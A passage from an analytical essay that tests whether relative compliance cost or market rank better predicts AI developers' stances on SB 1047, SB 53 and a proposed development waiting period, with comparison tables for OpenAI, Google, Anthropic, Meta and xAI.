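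In climate and ozone policy, then, relative cost predicted support better than rank did. Trying it on SB 1047 means asking who would have suffered more than its rivals:

| Developer | Burden of SB 1047 compared with rivals | Prediction | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Heavy, since the most users meant the most liability | Against | Against |
| Google | Heavy, with many users and checks on cloud customers | Against | Against |
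| Anthropic | Light, with few users and a detailed safety protocol | For | Leaned for |
| Meta | Heavy, since anyone could alter its open models | Against | Against |
| xAI | Unclear, with few users but no published protocol | Unclear | For |

Relative cost correctly predicts the stances of all four companies for which it makes a prediction, while rank correctly predicted one in five. But some of these burdens are known from the companies' own letters of complaint, so the prediction partly relies on the stances it is meant to predict. Kennard avoided that problem by measuring coal near a firm's premises, which doesn't depend on what its lobbyists write. Rough equivalents for AI companies include the number of users, whether the weights are open, and whether the company already publishes a safety framework.

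Relative cost explains other cases less well. SB 53 gave Anthropic little edge over OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's endorsement needs another explanation. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed an AI agent for safety. If so, a slowdown would have cost Meta less than a company that had not waited, and he should have liked the idea more than he did.

New cases may arrive soon. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with Amodei's speed limit among the ideas on the table. Depending on the wording, its waiting period could bind only the strongest developer or every developer in turn, and the theories disagree about who would support each version:

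| Theory | Wait binds only the strongest developer | Wait binds every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-laggard pattern | Anthropic for, Meta and xAI against | Anthropic for, Meta and xAI against |
| Type of rule | Anthropic against, Meta and xAI for | Anthropic for, Meta and xAI against |
| Owner's beliefs | Anthropic and xAI for, Meta against | Anthropic and xAI for, Meta against |

The first version of the rule is the better test because the three theories differ in their predictions about it. Relative cost and type of rule would predict much the same thing there, so distinguishing them would require a testing or audit law for which companies of equal rank start from different safety practices.
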